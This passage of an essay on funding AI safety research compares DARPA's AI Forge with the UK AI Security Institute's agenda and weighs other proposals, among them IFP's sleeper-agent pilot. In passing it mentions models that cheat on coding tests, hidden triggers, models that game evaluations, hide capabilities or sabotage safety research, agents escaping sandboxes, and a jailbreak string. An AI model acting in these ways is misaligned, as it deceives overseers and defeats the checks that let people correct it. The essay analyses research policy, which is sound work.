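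Chen and colleagues had a more discouraging result for students. The 30 runs that started from human researchers' ideas did about as well as the 30 that started from directions the agents chose. On problems with good tests, the study detected no benefit from people's suggestions. But people had chosen the ten failures and checked the tests, and Bowkis and colleagues think agents cannot yet be trusted with that kind of judgement. A fellowship programme would therefore do best to train people to ask good questions and find the flaws in a convincing answer.

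The main risk of fellowships is that companies will hire the graduates to make models more capable. Bush's committee feared instead that fellowships would draw people away from other work. A government could attach conditions to the fellowships, but the best students might then refuse them.

### One programme or many small bets

Suppose a government has $20 million. It can pay for one large programme or for 20 projects of $1 million, each based on a different idea. Assume that each small project has a 5 per cent chance of solving the problem, that one success is enough, and that everyone will recognise it.

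If the projects succeed or fail independently, the chance that all 20 fail is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36 per cent. The government then has a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, and should choose the single programme only if that programme's chance of success is higher.

But the projects may share an assumption. Suppose they all rely on the same view of how models learn, and there is a 50 per cent chance that this view is wrong. No project can work if it is wrong, and each has a 10 per cent chance if it is right. Every project still has a 5 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 44 per cent. A single programme with a 50 per cent chance would be more likely to succeed than this group of projects, though less likely than the independent ones.

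Small bets therefore work best when the projects are truly different, $1 million is enough to test an idea, and people can tell which project succeeded. They do badly when an idea can't work without a large team or expensive equipment.

The automated researchers offer some evidence on whether variety helps. Without guidance, they mostly copied the dominant approach in the literature. In 98 per cent of their attempts to reduce sycophancy, they trained the model on its own better answers. Their scores kept rising even though the variety of their ideas stayed flat or fell slightly. When Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas to start from, the agents did no better. Two other agents could propose only novel methods. In simulated conversations, the novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

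A government may have more reason to fund varied approaches when no test quickly shows which ideas work, since researchers who share an approach could all make the same mistake. OpenAI makes a similar case for supporting outside work, arguing that today's dominant methods might stop working as systems improve and that the field would then need ideas that don't depend on them. A grant agency does not guarantee this variety, since a review panel may favor proposals that all take the same fashionable approach.

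### What companies will fix for themselves

A government gets little for its money if it pays for research that companies would have done anyway. Companies have strong reasons to fix faults that their customers notice. One early-2025 Claude model, for example, often cheated on the tests programmers use to check code, and a customer who pays for working software will soon complain about this or switch to a rival. Leike reports that Anthropic's models became much better aligned over six months in 2025, and that OpenAI's and Google's improved around the same time.

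*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) agrees that more capable models have also been better aligned, but argues that the improvement has not kept up with the growing stakes. This is what one would expect if companies mainly fix what customers can see. They have less reason to pay for three other kinds of work:

- looking for faults that customers cannot detect, such as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave;
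- reducing harm to people who are not customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack;
- research that might show that a profitable model is unsafe to release.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, bases *The Launch Sequence*, its collection of proposals for AI projects, partly on this argument. IFP expects AI to bring risks that industry "isn't sufficiently incentivized to solve". The Federation of American Scientists also thinks that companies may neglect much of the research on trustworthy AI, and that academics could usefully do it.

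Companies pay for some of this work. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, or about £5.6 million, to Britain's Alignment Project, roughly a fifth of the fund. OpenAI says the money does not influence which projects the fund selects. The gift shows that a company can value research it does not want to do itself, though the company could easily stop giving.

A government could also change companies' incentives. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies will not achieve it without regulation. If the law required a company to show that its model was safe before release, the company would have to pay for much of the research. It would also have a reason to hire researchers who were likely to approve the model, so the government would still need independent experts to check their work.

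### Proposals for new funders

Several American organisations want to go further than the existing programmes. The most specific plan is IFP's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*. A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until something triggers it to act against its users. IFP proposes a $250 million pilot, more than 12 times the budget of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. Some teams would test how well leading companies guard against sleeper agents when they select data and train models, while others would assess the available defences and look for gaps. A successful pilot could grow into a programme costing billions. IFP argues that neither industry nor universities are making enough progress, given how quickly businesses are adopting AI.

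Finding hidden triggers in AI models is a plausible subject for a mission, because one team can plant a trigger and another can try to find it. But finding triggers that researchers planted does not prove that a team would find one that an enemy planted.

FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a permanent institution. It argues that AI may improve quickly enough to create new threats within a few years, including loss of human control, easier access to weapons of mass destruction, and surprise advances by other countries. Unlike a one-year project, a permanent centre could keep its experts together as the threats changed. But it could also become hard to abolish, which is what Frank Jewett feared in 1945 about a federal science agency.

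The most drastic plan, *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, would compel the leaders of the top AI companies to cooperate in a joint venture with the government. Officials in the Department of Energy or a civilian agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology would oversee it. This could solve the problem of access, since the companies could not simply refuse. But the original Manhattan Project had a clear goal, to build a bomb, whereas this one would first have to write national safety protocols and decide which research was safe enough to leave outside the project. Those decisions would require settling much of what alignment researchers still dispute.

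Focused research organisations, the temporary teams on which Kratsios modelled X-Labs, are a smaller option. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) wants each to have a chief executive and a single team from industry and universities, because a common aim is easier to maintain within one organisation than among professors in several. According to FAS's *Team Science needs Teamwork*, the NSF's planned Tech Labs would work similarly, with $10 million to $50 million a year, and could study AI.

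The format of these two proposals would suit some AI safety work, though neither is specifically about AI safety. A team could spend five years building tests for failures that appear only after an agent has worked for several days, release them publicly, and then disband. The format would not suit a mathematician who does not yet know what to test.

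## What would a defence patron do to AI safety research?

DARPA is open about wanting to influence AI research, whereas Paul Forman had to infer from budgets and research topics that military money had redirected American physics. In its first list of AI Forge challenges, DARPA writes that a focus on security and reliability "helps steer the broader AI community" towards capabilities needed for national security. DARPA could do this the way military money may have affected postwar science, by changing which fields grow, which problems researchers choose, what they can publish and what their students learn.

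### A smaller share of the money

The military paid for nearly all academic physics research around 1950, so physicists had few other sources of funding. AI safety researchers have more patrons. AI Forge's rules give no total budget, but in October 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, listed the programme at $40 million. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age* reprints the announcement, which does not specify how many years the money covers. At the first cycle's limit per project, $40 million would pay for 26 projects.

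If we add Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the two British programmes and Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, the total is about $216 million, and AI Forge accounts for less than a fifth of it. This excludes ordinary grants and the companies' own research.

An American professor has less choice than these figures suggest. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems has closed. Britain's Alignment Project accepts applications from anywhere in the world, and the UK AI Security Institute had expected to reopen them in summer 2026. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely that year. The NSF still gives ordinary computing grants, but it is making fewer grants overall.

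The other recent American programme, CLARA, also belongs to DARPA. It combines machine learning with automated reasoning, which is software that reaches conclusions by logical steps people can check (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). DARPA could therefore have a large influence on safety research at American universities while paying for only a small part of such research worldwide.

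### Two research agendas

The UK AI Security Institute is a civilian body, so its agenda is a useful comparison with DARPA's. The table compares AI Forge's two lists of challenges with the institute's *Our Research Agenda*.

| Question | AI Forge | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| How can people contain an agent that may have its own aims? | Sandboxes and automatic intervention while the agent works | Monitoring and restrictions, tested in copies of AI companies' systems |
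| Does a model behave differently when it detects a test? | Tests that change so that agents cannot game them | Ways to catch models that hide what they can do |
| How can a model withstand poisoned training data? | Included | Included |
| Can people trust research done by AI? | Verify results beyond human expertise | Detect an AI that sabotages safety research |
| What if a system keeps learning while in use? | Protect it from an enemy's false data | Use the extra training to keep it honest as conditions change |
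| How can people ensure that a system far more capable than they are is honest? | No separate challenge | The alignment team's first priority |
| How can people stop criminals from using AI? | Absent | Included |
| Can AI manipulate its users or make them emotionally dependent? | Absent | Included |
| How will AI affect jobs and markets? | Absent | Included |
| How can people stop governments from misusing AI? | Absent | Absent |

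The two agendas overlap most on control and security. A researcher who studies whether models cheat when they know they are being tested could work for either patron and ask much the same scientific question. AI Forge would probably want her to test an agent on a military planning task, while the institute might want her to test one that writes code inside an AI company.

The military framing matters more when it settles a question in advance. In its first list, DARPA says that the benefits of continual learning, in which a system updates itself from new data during use, outweigh the risks. Suppose a system learns to recognise enemy vehicles from photographs sent in each day, and the enemy starts planting misleading ones. AI Forge would pay someone to filter out the bad photographs or make the system forget them. A researcher who suspected that such a system should not learn in the field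 would have to argue against the premise of the challenge.

DARPA and the British institute also differ on speed. DARPA says national security needs AI that acts faster than traditional human oversight allows, so it wants ways to correct an agent without disrupting a fast-paced mission. The British institute wants to measure how well human reviewers catch an AI's sabotage. The two aims are compatible, and DARPA also wants models that stop and ask for guidance when the stakes are high. But a patron that requires speed is less likely to pay for research on when to slow down.

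The subjects missing from AI Forge mostly concern people outside the armed forces. DARPA's task does not include protecting lonely people from manipulative chatbots, so the omission is reasonable. It would become a problem only if AI Forge drew away researchers who would otherwise have studied those subjects, or if the government decided that AI Forge was enough.

### The question neither agenda lists

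DARPA's aim for AI control is to build systems that "reliably execute human intent", but this leaves open whose intent a system should execute and what it should refuse to do. Suppose an official tells an agent to search private messages for critics of the government. An agent that always obeys its operator would do so, and would be safe in DARPA's sense even though it endangered the people it identified.

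Some of AI Forge's research might help prevent this. DARPA wants verifiable records of what an agent did and why, and a court or parliamentary committee could use them to investigate the official. But the challenges describe these records as a tool for operators, and nobody has asked researchers to design them for an outside inspector.

The UK AI Security Institute does not list misuse by governments either. Its closest research topic is AI systems that influence people imperceptibly "for commercial or political ends", which could include government propaganda. Since this institute is civilian, the omission is more likely to come from government funding in general than from defence funding in particular, and moving the money from a defence agency to a civilian one might not correct it.

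### What the comparison can show

The distortion thesis is about what researchers would have studied without the money. The agendas do not show this, because they show only what each patron is willing to ask for in public.

DARPA wrote its list for universities, while most of the British agenda describes the work of the institute's own staff. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* is a closer match for DARPA's list because it was written for applicants to the Alignment Project. It covers how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. It is narrower than the institute's full agenda, leaving out crime, jobs and emotional dependence. But the institute also invites projects on problems the document does not list, whereas AI Forge applicants must choose one of the published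 challenges.

The institute is also an imperfect civilian control group, because it gives priority to risks that threaten national security and its partners include Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. It says it cannot publish all its research aims, and it gives no details of its work on dual-use science, which covers scientific abilities that people could misuse. It may therefore be working in secret on subjects missing from its agenda. The agenda also dates from 2025, so some of AI Forge's greater emphasis on agents may simply reflect another year of progress in AI.

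A better test would compare proposals that the same researchers sent to both funders. If the researchers changed only the introduction, DARPA would mostly be influencing their vocabulary. If they changed the experiments, Forman's argument would apply to AI safety too.

### Students and benchmarks

AI Forge's one-year projects are too short to support a doctoral student through to graduation, so they may affect students mainly through benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems.

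DARPA wants AI Forge to leave behind shared tools, common standards and credible benchmarks, and its open licences will let anyone use the software. Suppose a team publishes a good test of whether an agent stays within its permissions, set in a simulated military supply network. A student in another country might adopt it because it is free and other papers report scores on it. She would then spend two years improving agents at a task the military chose, without applying for military money.

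Stuart Leslie thought courses and textbooks had spread military priorities at MIT and Stanford in this way. Benchmarks could spread them more quickly. But a military supply network is similar to a civilian one, so a student who learns to control an agent in the first has probably learned something useful elsewhere.

### Open results and restricted teams

AI Forge treats its work as fundamental research and expects open licences, whereas the Navy kept its maps of the sea floor secret. AI Forge's restrictions apply mainly to people.

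The rules have loosened slightly. In its June request, DARPA expected to limit all key research staff to American citizens and permanent residents. The later rules on the GovSignals site apply that limit only to project leaders and co-leaders. A foreign researcher on a work visa can therefore be a technical lead, but to get approval she must submit a written justification, a separate form and two identity documents.

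If a professor who is a citizen has six doctoral students, four of them foreign, he can enter AI Forge, but he has to get those four approved or leave them out. A professor working on a visa cannot lead a project. Foreign students may therefore choose a different subject, which would reduce the supply of safety researchers in a country that trains many of them.

Since the results will be public, these limits make more sense as protection for things the team uses in its research, such as a company's unreleased model. That would justify checking people who need access to such things, but it is a weaker reason for stopping a foreign professor from leading a project that uses an ordinary cloud service.

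The restrictions could also tighten. In January 2026 Emil Michael, the department's head of research, ordered stronger protection of the research it funds against foreign exploitation, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Picks 20 University Teams for $150M MURI Awards*. In its June request, DARPA asked universities whether they could handle controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts but does not classify.

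### When secrecy is justified

Some safety results would be dangerous to publish immediately. Suppose researchers find a string of words that makes every major chatbot ignore its safeguards. Criminals could use it as soon as it was published, but telling the companies first would give them time to block it.

This works only when someone can fix the fault. A company cannot recall copies of an open-weight model it has released, and the UK AI Security Institute notes that users can train away such a model's refusals. Keeping an attack secret might still delay less skilled users, but they may eventually find it themselves.

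Safety research can also speed up capabilities. In its first list, DARPA asks for automated judges that can assess scientific work done by AI. A company could use the same judge to train a model, which would design a thousand experiments and learn to produce designs that the judge scores highly. DARPA says openly that the challenge seeks to "advance AI systems" that carry out research. The British institute faces a similar problem. To find out how dangerous a model could be, its staff build the most capable hacking agents they can, and instructions for building one would be useful to a hacker.

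Secrecy is a particular problem for safety because outsiders cannot find the mistakes in a secret method, and other companies and countries cannot adopt it. If an American laboratory learns how to stop agents from escaping their sandboxes, Americans have good reason to want Chinese companies to use the method too, because an escaped agent can attack computers anywhere. The best case for secrecy therefore covers only working attack methods and results that would greatly increase capabilities. Researchers could usually still publish that a safeguard failed and how to repair it.

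A defence agency has experience keeping such secrets, but it may keep too many. An officer who learns that an enemy could confuse his targeting system will want to keep that secret, even if hospitals use a similar model.

### The case for a defence patron

Defence funding can support long projects. The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), run by the research offices of the Army, Navy and Air Force, has funded university science since 1985. In October 2026 it awarded 20 teams about $7.5 million each over five years, or $1.5 million a year, ExecutiveGov reports. AI Forge's first cycle has the same annual limit, but its awards last only one year. The new MURI awards still depend on the teams' progress and on funding from Congress, and the services choose the subject areas. Even so, a five-year award would let a professor take on a doctoral student and try an idea that might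 fail at first.

A defence patron also has people who need the research. Armed forces will use AI whether or not it is safe, which is why the LessWrong post welcomed AI Forge. An academic paper on agents that exceed their permissions may have little effect, but an officer who has to certify such an agent before using it has reason to read the paper.

ARI, an advocacy group that wants Congress to build on AI Forge, makes the related argument that better assurance would let the government use AI in high-risk settings, for example to find weaknesses in infrastructure before attackers do. This is a real benefit, but it also means that successful safety research could lead the military to use AI more widely. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons might refuse AI Forge's money even if DARPA let her choose every experiment, for the same reason that Norbert Wiener refused to share his wartime report.

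The third advantage is access to classified systems. Researchers cannot find out how an agent behaves on an intelligence network by studying a chatbot. But they could not publish much of what they learned on such a network, so a project cannot easily have this access and remain fundamental research, and AI Forge has so far chosen openness.

### Would a defence agency be as tolerant as the early ONR?

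ONR's early tolerance owed a good deal to its spare wartime money and its need to win over scientists who wanted to leave military work. It also helped that much of the research was too far from any weapon for naval leaders to be waiting for the results.

Universities now need less persuading. Nearly 130 answered DARPA's June request, although it gave them only three weeks. The NSF is making fewer grants, so universities have little power to demand better terms. Individual researchers have more, because AI companies also want to hire them, so DARPA may have to offer more freedom to attract the best.

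AI is also much closer to military use than the perceptron was in 1958. DARPA writes that AI is already entering "warfighting functions", and the Governing Council will expect a demonstration after a year. People waiting for a working tool are less likely to let a scientist follow a surprising result in another direction.

Other conditions still favour tolerance. At $40 million, AI Forge is a tiny expense for the Department of War, and the military has often left cheap research alone. The second list of challenges on the GovSignals site leaves researchers more room than the first. CLARA shows that DARPA will fund an approach that differs from the AI industry's usual one. Military and Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* says CLARA's participants are expected to produce open-source software.

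AI Forge seems unlikely to repeat ONR's early tolerance. The services' basic research offices, including ONR itself, are better candidates because they already make five-year awards. They are also very selective, with 20 winning teams from 451 initial submissions in 2026, or about 4 per cent.

### Other patrons have interests too

AI companies may be a worse influence than the military on some subjects. DARPA tells the companies that AI Forge will let them gain "national security credibility" and help shape the infrastructure for verifying AI systems. A company that helps design a test can prepare its own models for it. Companies that join the forum may also see what universities wrote in June about their own abilities, which could help the companies decide whom to hire.

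Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, notes that it is unusual for competing companies to share a fund, as they do in the Alignment Project. Sharing it should make it harder for any one company to protect its own product. The arrangement helps less where the companies' interests coincide, for example if research suggested that regulators should delay all their next models.

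Expert advisers guide the fund's research focus, according to the UK AI Security Institute. One of them, the Boston University computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, has a technical reason for supporting its search for provable guarantees. She thinks alignment methods must withstand strong pressure from the systems themselves. The source of funding mattered to Geoffrey Hinton, who left the United States partly because he disliked depending on military money. Many of the alternatives to military money now involve companies that build the technology he helped to create.

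Philanthropists can support work that neither officials nor companies want. But a few large donors who share a view of AI risk could narrow the field as much as a defence agency could. Much of their money also comes from technology fortunes. Schmidt Sciences, another of the Alignment Project's funders, was founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. Donovan doubts that philanthropy and business could replace federal support for science in general. They come closer to replacing it in AI safety, since Open Philanthropy's 2025 call was about as large as the sum announced for AI Forge.

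A civilian agency run by scientists would avoid military and commercial purposes, but it would raise Harley Kilgore's question of who could hold it responsible. AI safety is a small field, and many of its experts have worked for AI companies, taken money from the same donors or trained one another's students. If these experts chose the topics and judged the proposals, they might favour research on the risks they already worried about, and the public would have no simple way to object.

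Civilian control by elected officials has its own dangers. Donovan reports that scientists he has spoken to have to justify every project under the Genesis Mission to get Department of Energy funding. The Mansfield Amendment placed a similar requirement on military research, except that the required purpose is now AI-driven discovery. The NSF and the Department of War also answer to the same President, and in October 2026 they agreed to cooperate on AI Forge and other programmes.

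Any of these public agencies would find it difficult to support research on how governments might misuse AI, because the research could be about their own superiors. A charity could pay for it without asking a minister, but could not give researchers the access to government systems that they would need to find out whether the misuse was happening.
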